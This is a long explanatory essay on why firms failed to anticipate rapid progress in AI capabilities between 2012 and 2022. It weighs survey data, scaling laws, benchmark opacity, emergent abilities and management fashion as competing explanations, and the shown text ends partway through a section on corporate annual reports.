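# Why Firms Failed to Anticipate Rapid Progress in AI Capabilities

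## What happened from 2012 to 2022, and what firms expected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems to do tasks that people normally need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a game. Since about 2012, most progress in AI has come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself on many examples until its answers are good, instead of following rules written by programmers. Over the following ten years, researchers extended this method from labelling photographs to writing letters, essays and computer code on request. The systems that do this writing are large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can do many language tasks as a result. When OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, released one to the general public in November 2022, most companies had no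 plan for it. There are at least four explanations for this, and under one of them the companies made no mistake.

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, whether or not anyone uses it to do them. Adoption is a firm's use of AI in its work. Nearly everything executives told survey-takers about AI before 2022 concerned adoption, while the surprise of 2022 was mostly about capabilities.

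### The decade in research

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program made of many simple adjustable units, in the ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which AI systems are scored; here the task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An old method, given enough pictures and fast graphics chips, had beaten the hand-designed ones by a wide margin.
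- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A learning program could now master a game with far too many positions to search one by one.
- October 2018: Google researchers trained a network called BERT to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, then adapted it with small changes to eleven language tasks and set a new best score on every one. General reading first and the particular task afterwards worked better than building a separate system for each task.
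- February 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs. It also made passable attempts at summary and translation, which nobody had trained it to do.
- January 2020: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models, which made the return on building bigger ones roughly predictable.
- May 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and of much the same design, picked up new tasks from a few examples typed into the request.
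- November 2022: ChatGPT put a chat window on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who could type could now use such a model, and millions did within weeks.

The scaling laws deserve a longer look, because they are the best candidate for a warning that firms could have read. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, from under a thousand adjustable numbers ("parameters") up to 1.5 billion, and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of text it had not seen. As long as there was plenty of training data, the error $L$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

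$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$

where $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The exponent is small, so improvement is expensive: doubling the size of a model cuts its error by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. But the curve was remarkably steady over several orders of magnitude, and similar curves held for data and computing power. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had published curves of this kind in 2017. DeepMind's staff revised the recipe in 2022, when they found that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

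A firm cannot sell lower prediction error, though. A bank cannot tell from a 16% cut in error whether a model can now summarise a loan file, and the curves did not show which tasks a bigger model would master. Four months later, people who tried GPT-3 found out what some of those tasks were.

### What executives said and did

Many firms were enthusiastic about AI. For *Reshaping Business With Artificial Intelligence*, Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2017) surveyed more than 3,000 executives, managers and analysts in 112 countries for the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG. Of these, 84% believed that AI would win or keep a competitive advantage for their organisation, and 75% that it would take them into new businesses. Only 14% saw a large effect on their products and services at the time, but 63% expected one within five years. But only 23% of organisations used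 AI in at least some offerings or processes (5% did so extensively), another 23% were running pilots, and fewer than 39% had an AI strategy.

The five years ended in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT was released. Ransbotham and colleagues had chosen that horizon because they thought it "reasonably foreseeable". They suspected that the more dramatic effects would come over the next ten or twenty years, but left that period to an appendix. They did publish a general warning in a magazine for managers in 2017, urging companies to draw up scenarios because AI would reach professions that rely on knowledge and judgment.

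The AI that everyone had in mind was a program that a firm trains on its own records. Airbus used one to match new faults on its A350 production line against old ones, and the Chinese insurer Ping An used one to verify borrowers' faces. Ransbotham and colleagues cautioned that off-the-shelf programs were "likely to be limited in their capability and effect", and the chief information officer of a large drug company compared vendors' products to "very young children" who needed too much raising. A big Western insurer whose AI work consisted of "experimenting with chatbots" was given as an example of a laggard. This was fair advice about the products of 2017, but it assumed that a firm had to train AI on its own data. Large language models overturned that assumption, since GPT-3 arrived already trained and needed only a typed request. A manager who followed the advice would have wrongly looked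 for the next advance in the firm's own databases.

Two years later, hopes were just as high, but results were thin. *Winning With AI* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey with 2,555 responses, gathered in the spring of 2019, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Nine in ten respondents saw AI as an opportunity, and the share who saw some risk had risen from 37% to 45%. Yet seven in ten companies reported little or no impact so far. Of the companies that had invested significantly, 40% reported no business gains. Across the whole sample, 65% were not yet seeing value from their recent investments, but 93% still expected some. The chief operating officer of Generali Italia, an insurer, was surprised at how few products worked without extensive tailoring, even for an ordinary task like employee expenses.

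Experience like this can produce a hype discount, where people believe claims about a technology less after earlier claims failed. The 93% figure suggests that the discount was still small, or at least that people did not admit to it in a survey about AI.

Both surveys drew on people with some interest in the subject, and the 2017 survey included the magazine's readers. Official figures are much lower. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that the US Census Bureau sent to 850,000 firms in 2018. It covered machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. As of 2017, 5.8% of firms used at least one of these technologies in producing goods or services, and fewer than 3% used any given one. Only 1.1% of firms were testing one without yet using it, so adoption was not about to rise sharply. Manufacturing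 and information had the highest rates, at about 12% each, while finance was below 6% despite its many digital records.

The gap between one company in five and one in seventeen is mostly a matter of who answered. Private surveys oversample large companies, as McElheran and colleagues point out, and large companies were different: most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI. Weighting firms by their number of employees lifts the figure from 5.8% to 18%. The average firm in the census sample, once weighted to match the country, had 21 employees. It would be odd to blame a business of that size for not following machine-learning research, so the question of fault is really about large firms, the ones with strategy departments and technology budgets. (Adoption has since spread widely: around the start of 2026, 69% of firms in the four-country survey *Firm Data on AI* were using AI.)

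### The question nobody put

This optimism was about AI in general. An executive who expected a competitive advantage from AI in 2017 may have been thinking of fraud detection, robots or better sales forecasts. Answers to questions like "By what year will a program draft a customer letter that your staff would send unchanged?" would help show whether executives misjudged language models, but no published executive survey of the period appears to have asked one.

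For *Deep Shift* (2015), the World Economic Forum asked 816 executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector when they expected 21 events to happen. 75% expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025, 45% expected an AI on a company's board of directors by then, and 78% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of all cars on US roads. Driverless cars did not reach 10% by 2025. The list also included a 3D-printed liver and internet-connected clothes, but no event in which a machine writes, summarises, translates or holds a conversation.

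The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* comes closest to a forecast about language. For the report, chief executives and heads of human resources at large employers estimated how much of their organisations' work machines already did and how much they would do by 2022.

| Share of task hours performed by machines | 2018 estimate | Forecast for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 29% | 42% |
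| Information and data processing, search and transmission | 46% | 62% |
| Communicating and interacting | 23% | 30% |
| Reasoning and decision-making | 18% | 27% |

However, the row on communicating is about adoption. An employer could answer "30%" while believing that no machine would ever write a decent paragraph, because automated phone menus and booking systems also communicate. An employer who expected fluent machines could give the same answer if they thought customers would refuse to talk to them.

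Employers' forecasts of adoption were too high. In the survey's 2020 edition, they expected machines to do 47% of business tasks by 2025. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) put the actual share at 34%, one percentage point above the 2020 estimate, and employers had by then lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027. The editions drew on different samples, and all the figures are respondents' guesses about their own organisations, so a gap of a point or two means little, but a 13-point shortfall is harder to explain that way. Employers were overestimating how fast they would automate in the same years that GPT-3 and its successors were improving quickly, so the common view that business underestimated AI is too simple.

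### Three kinds of error, and when a miss is a fault

Firms could be wrong about what AI would be able to do, when it would be able to do it, or what it would mean for them. An insurer in 2019 might have employed several hundred people to write to claimants. If its leaders believed that no program would ever write an acceptable claims letter, they were wrong about capability. If they expected such a program, but only around 2040, they were wrong about timing, as were many AI researchers. They could also have been right about both but wrong about the consequences, if they assumed that the program would need years of training on the insurer's own letters and so would favour old firms with big archives over new competitors. The surveys of 2017 and 2019 suggest that this last error was easy to make.

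The errors can also cancel out. Leaders who were quite wrong about capability may have spent nothing on AI in 2019 and so avoided joining the 65% who saw no value from their spending. This is one reason to treat bad forecasts and bad decisions separately.

The surveys show that respondents were too optimistic about the timing of AI in general, but they contain nothing about the capabilities of language models. There is no record of what firms' leaders believed about those capabilities, so the claim that firms did not see them coming is an inference from what firms failed to prepare.

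A firm was at fault for missing a development only if it could have obtained the information at reasonable cost and gained by acting on it. Let $c$ be the cost of keeping watch, $p$ the chance that watching would have revealed the development in time, and $G$ the gain from acting compared with carrying on as before. Watching was worth its cost only if $pG > c$. A bank with $20 million to gain and a one-in-ten chance of learning something useful in time could sensibly have spent up to $2 million, while a firm of 21 people could perhaps have spared an afternoon. All three quantities have to be judged by what a firm could have known at the time, because after November 2022 $p$ looks like 1 for every firm. $G$ is also not always positive, since a company that bought early might have paid for tools that cheaper and better ones replaced a year later.

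Information about AI also became easier to get over the period, so the verdict may differ by year. In 2017 a firm would have needed someone who could read research papers. From November 2019 anybody with some programming skill could download the full GPT-2 for free. OpenAI let outside developers try GPT-3 from June 2020 through a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. A development that leaders could have learned of with reasonable effort but did not consider is a blind spot. A blind spot is a fault only if the second condition also holds, that acting on the development would have been worthwhile.

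There are four competing explanations for why firms failed to anticipate this progress. The first is that AI had opaque capabilities, whose business implications outsiders could not work out from published measures, so the information was never really available. The second is that leaders heard plenty about AI but treated it as infotainment, following the news and talks out of interest or for novelty without basing any decisions on them. The third is that nobody in the firm was responsible for watching AI, so it never got strategic attention, which is the time and staff that leaders commit to an issue so that it can change plans or budgets. The fourth is that firms made no mistake, because the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an investment until it knows more, was greater than any benefit of starting early.

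## The view that AI capabilities could not be read from outside

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company had read everything OpenAI published in the first half of 2020, including the scaling laws and the paper on GPT-3. Her company employed several hundred people to write to claimants, and its board wanted to know whether a program would soon do that work. If AI's capabilities were opaque, she could not have answered the board's question from these papers, however carefully she read them. She would have had to work out how a lower prediction error would affect benchmark scores, what those scores meant for real letters, how often the letters would be right, and how much money that would save. In 2020 nobody had measured most of these relationships, and researchers still argue about some of them.

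### From prediction error to a test score

Researchers call a language model's average prediction error its loss, $L$, and often restate it as perplexity, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions of the next word are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Under the scaling laws, doubling the size of such a model would only lower its perplexity to about 17.

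Analysts have trouble judging a model's capabilities from its loss because loss is an average over all the words. In a letter refusing a claim, most words serve grammar or politeness, and perhaps ten matter, such as the sum, the date, the clause number and the word "not". A model can lower its loss a good deal just by predicting the other words better.

Benchmarks at least test something that a person would recognise. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, came out in September 2020, and random guessing scores 25% on it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The analyst could have noted that a hundredfold increase in size had added 11.5 points, and guessed that another would raise the score to about 55%. By 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot tell how badly her rule would have failed,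 but specialists who forecast benchmark scores also predicted scores that were too low.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored, based on five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model answers a question correctly if it assigns the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. A model that gives the right option 40% passes if the most probable wrong option has 35% and fails if that option has 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as the model grows, which the scaling laws do not cover.

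### The dispute over emergent abilities

For a while, some abilities seemed impossible to predict, even inside the laboratories. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. If abilities arrive this way, a firm learns little about its next model by testing the current one.

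In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability $r$. The chance of a fully correct answer is $r^5$, which is 3% when $r$ is 50%, 33% when it is 80%, and 77% when it is 95%. Steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap if partly correct answers get no credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit to GPT-3's answers, the leap became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests had appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

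Their argument explains a large share of the jumps and suggests that someone with the right data could have predicted them. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models. But it announced this only in March 2023, and outsiders had no such series of small models to work from. The jumps were also real for an insurer, which cannot use a letter that offers a claimant $41,350 instead of $14,350, even though three of the five digits are right.

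### From a test score to a useful tool

A benchmark score is also a poor guide to tasks the benchmark doesn't test. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The analyst could have concluded from MMLU that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but not that it was good enough to read a claims file and apply the policy.

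Real work also has many steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole job. If a program gets each step right with probability $r$, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes a job of $n$ steps with probability $r^n$:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
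| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step job rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the whole job rises from 35% to 90%. On a benchmark of single steps, the same gain might look like a minor improvement on tasks that models had nearly mastered.

Whether a program that gets 35% or 90% of drafts right is worth paying for depends on how long the drafts take to check. Suppose a clerk needs $T$ minutes to write a letter and $t$ minutes to check a draft, always notices a bad draft, and then writes the letter from scratch. If the draft is right with probability $q$, a letter takes $t + (1-q)T$ minutes on average, so the program saves time only if $q > t/T$. If writing takes 20 minutes and checking takes 10, $q$ must be above 50%. At 35%, a letter takes 23 minutes on average, which is longer than writing it without the program. At 90%, it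 takes 12 minutes, and the insurer needs far fewer clerks. No laboratory could publish $t/T$ for this insurer's letters, and in 2020 the insurer had no reason to know it either.

The formula also assumes that the clerk knows how far to trust the program. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. In their mathematical model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI system. If the worker judges the system correctly, a better system always raises their joint output. If the worker overrates it and cuts effort too much, a better system can lower joint output over some range. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. This result is theoretical, but Qi and Wang cite an experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make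 them more than 20% faster, took 19% longer with the tools, and believed afterwards that they had saved time. People can misjudge a tool even when they are using it on their own work, so it is hard to blame an executive for misjudging it from a published score.

### Models that outsiders could not try

Trying a model can show what it is good for when published figures do not, but before 2022 the owners of the strongest models often did not allow this. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, citing fears of misuse. It never released GPT-3 for others to run, and at first it admitted developers only through a waiting list. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and a much larger model, PaLM, in April 2022. DeepMind described its model Gopher in December 2021. Before ChatGPT came out, ordinary companies could not use any of these three models in their work and had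 to judge them by examples the developers had picked.

Firms could not realistically build a model comparable to GPT-3 themselves, since even Microsoft had trouble reproducing BERT. Free models were available, such as the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which the volunteer group EleutherAI released in June 2021, but they were much weaker than GPT-3 and could easily have led a firm to underestimate the technology.

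Firms could reasonably blame restricted access in 2020, but much less reasonably in 2022. OpenAI had dropped its waiting list by then, and in January 2022 it began giving customers, by default, versions of GPT-3 that it had tuned using people's ratings. For most of the year before ChatGPT's release, a firm in a country that OpenAI served could therefore have tried a closely related model for a few dollars.

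### Later attempts to fill the gaps

Since then, researchers have built some of the measures that the analyst lacked. This supports her case, because they would have had little reason to build them if the older benchmarks had answered her question. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote that despite rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning, "it remains unclear how these gains translate into economic value". They collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

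In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators rated 46% of submissions as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, and about 18% had corrupted files. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. These were up-to-date systems whose makers could cite excellent exam results, so an executive who had relied on those results would have expected far too much of them.

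An executive who relied on the 2.5% would soon have underestimated the models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The same table shows that exam scores are only loosely related to performance on paid work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many academic fields, two of the other models scored 57.2% and 67.7%, yet they scored almost the same on the Remote Labor Index, at 20.8% and 21.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam, only 6.5 points above the better of the two, but did nearly twice as well on the freelance projects.

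Even with this index, the insurer could not settle its question. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the client or working in a team. Many of the projects they included were visual, whereas the agents of 2025 already did comparatively well at writing reports. A model could therefore score low overall and still write good letters.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures the gap between doing something once and doing it every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.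 By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

These figures also show that the ten-step calculation is too simple, because it treats mistakes as independent. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% right on a single try. If its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 correct answers in a row only 23% of the time, but it did so 63% of the time. Models fail some questions repeatedly and almost never fail others. A firm can benefit from this pattern if it learns which cases to keep away from the program, but those cases may be hard to identify. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three. And about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got right only some of the time.

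Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their results probably make models look less reliable than they are in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about pictures, which matter little for letters. No one asked people to answer 16 times in a row, either. The human testers got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, and the insurer's clerks presumably make mistakes too.

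### Perplexity again, and secrecy

The relation between prediction error and ability became a policy matter in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of loss, a measure of prediction error, going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories use such figures to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, for example to science or programming problems.

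Models that OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025 show how much this stage matters. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Someone comparing the two models by loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

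In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned with human ratings to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT owed much of its appeal to similar tuning. Someone who had followed the scaling curves since 2020 would have missed this improvement, because the curves did not measure how tuning affected people's preferences.

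Laboratories also have a reason to keep their best evidence private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". METR faced the same problem in autumn 2026 when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public learned the main result, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, from news reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted material had several plausible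 interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain even after seeing it.

Access to unpublished information still made a difference. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was written with access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

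Secrecy of this kind was less of an obstacle to outsiders in the decade before ChatGPT than in 2026. OpenAI published GPT-3's size, an outline of its training data and its results on dozens of tests, and Google and DeepMind were about as open in their papers. Until 2022, outsiders mostly lacked permission to use the models and a way to interpret the published numbers.

### Why public evidence was not enough

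Most people who reject the opacity explanation point out that the decisive evidence was free. The scaling curves were public in January 2020, and by that summer anyone could read GPT-3's essays, jokes and computer code online. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 included a test that a board could understand. People who read news articles of about 200 words could tell GPT-3's articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. A board could have concluded from this result, without any theory of benchmarks, that programs might soon write passable letters.

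The usual reply is that neither the curves nor the samples showed which jobs would be affected. A program that can imitate a news article may still invent a clause in an insurance policy, and OpenAI itself warned that GPT-3 contradicted itself and lost coherence in longer texts. The best-known guide to which jobs were at risk would have misled the analyst. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University ranked 702 occupations by how easily computers could take them over. They put the chance at about 4% for both writers and developers of application software, among the safer occupations on the list. Writing and programming were among the first things people used ChatGPT for.

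This reply works for an economist who has to rank 702 occupations, but much less well for a firm that only has to know about its own. The analyst did not need to work out from a model's loss, and then from its MMLU score, how well it would write letters. Once she had access to GPT-3, she could have made up 20 claims, to avoid sending customers' data to an outside company, asked the model to write a letter for each, and given the letters to an experienced clerk with a stopwatch. That would have measured $q$ and $t$ directly. In 2021 the result would probably have been discouraging. A single trial could not have measured the speed of progress, so she would have had to repeat it with each new model, which would have taken a few days a year. The opacity of the published measures explains why she could not have named November 2022 in advance, but it does not justify skipping the trial.

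## The view that leaders treated talk about AI as entertainment

The second explanation is that leaders treated talk about AI as entertainment. They enjoyed hearing about it, much as people enjoy hearing about space travel, but none of their decisions depended on it. If the insurer's board never asked for a letter-writing trial, this may explain why better than the published numbers do.

A simple test of whether leaders treated a talk about AI as entertainment is whether anything the speaker might have said could have changed a budget, a hire or a plan. Suppose the insurer's board is considering a two-person AI team that would cost $500,000 a year, and finding a usable program early would be worth $5 million. The team pays for itself only if the board puts the chance of finding one above 10%. Suppose the board's estimate is 5%, and there is a one in ten chance that a talk will raise it to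 30%. At 30%, the board would hire the team and expect a profit of $1 million, so going to the talk is worth about $100,000. If no possible talk could raise the estimate above 10%, the talk is worth nothing as information, even if the directors enjoy it.

The test is whether a leader would have acted differently after hearing something different, so a leader who did nothing may still pass. If a board turns down a program after hearing that it gets a third of its drafts right, but would have said yes at 90%, the board has used the information properly.

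### How talk about AI reached leaders

On this view, leaders hear about AI through contests, conference talks and press stories, which organisers and editors choose for their novelty. Leaders come away feeling informed, but take no action because nobody has asked them to.

There is fairly good evidence on how the press covered AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the Reuters Institute's summary. A third of the sources came from industry, and most of these were chief executives and other senior managers. Academics, who were better placed to say what the systems could do, made up about 17% of sources,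 according to *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019). Journalists rarely asked whether an AI product was the best solution to the problem.

*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a later analysis of British news, argues that coverage of AI combined many separate technologies into one imaginary technology that could solve nearly any problem. An executive with this picture of AI would have been enthusiastic but would not have known whether a program could write a claims letter.

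These studies looked at articles, though, not at their readers. Chief executives also get information from consultants, trade magazines and their technology departments. Many of the people quoted were executives themselves, so business leaders were contributing to the coverage as well as reading it. The excitement was also justified. Scott Brennen, who led the research, granted in *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* that AI's influence might well prove massive, and complained mainly that the coverage left out the debate about it.

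Some experimental evidence suggests that a good talk makes people feel more informed than they are. Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos of the same explanation. In one, the speaker was fluent, and in the other, the speaker stumbled and read from notes. Students who saw the fluent speaker expected to remember about twice as much as the others expected to, but they remembered hardly any more. Most speakers at technology conferences are fluent, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with executives there.

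Even a bureau that sells talks distinguishes them from help with a decision. Speakers Associates' *Artificial Intelligence & Generative AI speakers*, a sales page from 2026, describes a keynote as giving a clear view of "what is changing" and suggests that clients whose priority is adoption may get more from a workshop. The advice is sensible, though it is partly an upsell because the bureau also sells workshops.

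### Management fashion

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) explains why businesses had a steady supply of new ideas long before AI. Shareholders, employees and others expect managers to use efficient means to important ends and to keep improving their methods. It is often unclear which methods are efficient, so managers need ones that other people believe are efficient and new. Consultants, gurus, business magazines and business schools compete to supply them. A management fashion is the resulting belief, widely shared but fairly short-lived, that a technique is at the forefront of progress.

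Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting where workers discuss how to improve the product. Promoters argued roughly that Japanese firms had quality circles and were doing well, so American firms should have them too. Articles on the subject multiplied in the early 1980s, peaked around 1983 and were back to their old level by 1986. Abrahamson cites an estimate that 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had given them up by 1987.

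This explains why managers hear about so many new things, and why they might discount the next one. But it doesn't fit the entertainment view well, because the companies in the example actually set up quality circles. If AI had been a fashion of the same kind, one would expect a wave of hasty spending, and the many AI pilots that Ransbotham and colleagues counted in 2017 look a little like that. Fashion would explain inaction only if managers could look progressive about AI without doing much. Abrahamson does allow that managers may only appear to use a technique. A chief executive in 2018 could perhaps have looked up to date by inviting a speaker to the annual retreat and approving one chatbot.

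Abrahamson would also object to treating the audience as fools. Managers follow fashions partly because they have real problems, such as a new competitor or a fall in quality, and hope to learn something that will help. Abrahamson repeated in a reply to readers, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), that fashions matter because they are more than a psychological phenomenon. Some of the people at an AI talk in 2018 were presumably looking for practical help, such as a way to answer letters faster, and did not find it there.

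### Why distant events stay vague

Construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, offers another reason why enthusiasm might not lead to plans. People think about the general point of distant events and the practical details of near ones. In one early experiment, students choosing between course assignments cared more about whether the topic was interesting when the work was some weeks away, and more about how hard it would be when it was due soon.

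An executive who thought of AI as something for the next decade was interested in the idea that AI would transform insurance. People leave details such as who would check the drafts, and how long checking would take, until later. Executives' language on earnings calls, where they discuss results with investors, fits this. CIO Dive reports that a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined these calls from 2000 to 2025. About 95% of what executives said about AI and productivity concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of what they said about productivity in other contexts.

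But a new technology has few past gains to talk about, so the 95% might only mean that executives were being accurate. Executives would probably also have been vague if AI's capabilities were hard to understand. The theory's experiments mostly concern students and small choices, and they don't help decide between these explanations.

### AlphaGo as a show

AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol is the clearest case of a technical result that reached the public as a performance. In the Korean newspaper report *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, 연 (2026) recalls that people around the world talked about the match at a time when even the term AI was unfamiliar. Commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played AlphaGo's famous 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had calculated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes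 before replying, lost the game, and called the program creative. The match also became the subject of a documentary film.

The engineers saw AlphaGo differently. Dean (2026), who teaches the system to students at Cornell University, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind built it from fairly standard pieces, and agrees with an engineer in the film who calls it "really a very, very simple program". Specialists were interested in how well ordinary parts worked together, which is harder to make a good film about.

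In 2016, AlphaGo meant little for the insurance company's claims letters. Go has fixed rules and ends in a win or a loss, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. A letter to a claimant has no such score. A board that treated the match as entertainment therefore missed very little about language. Leaders who treated GPT-3 the same way four years later risked missing more, because GPT-3 could write letters.

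Earlier demonstrations may have made that mistake easier. IBM's Watson had won a television quiz in 2011, and by 2020 executives had seen machines beat champions at several games without any effect on office work. Even Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted in a 2019 email that he had dismissed the leading laboratories while they competed over the best "game-playing stunt". This is one person's account, and no study appears to have recorded how companies in general reacted to AlphaGo.

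Some companies took the field seriously. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, results in games and elsewhere fed a "new frenzy" in which Google, Facebook and Microsoft put billions of dollars into acquisitions and research teams. AlphaGo's 2016 match cannot have caused all of this spending, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Unlike most insurers, these companies also employed people who could judge the methods for themselves.

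### What companies wrote in their annual reports

If leaders treated AI mainly as entertainment, we might expect their companies' formal statements about it to be mostly empty. Basnet, Elias and colleagues offer the best test of this for the years before ChatGPT in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025). They took the business descriptions from annual reports that 2,615 American companies filed with the stock-market regulator between 2005 and 2018. All belonged to the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest companies on the US stock market. The team searched the descriptions for 18 terms, from "machine learning" and "neural network" to "bot" and "optical character recognition". Two people separately classified each mention by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

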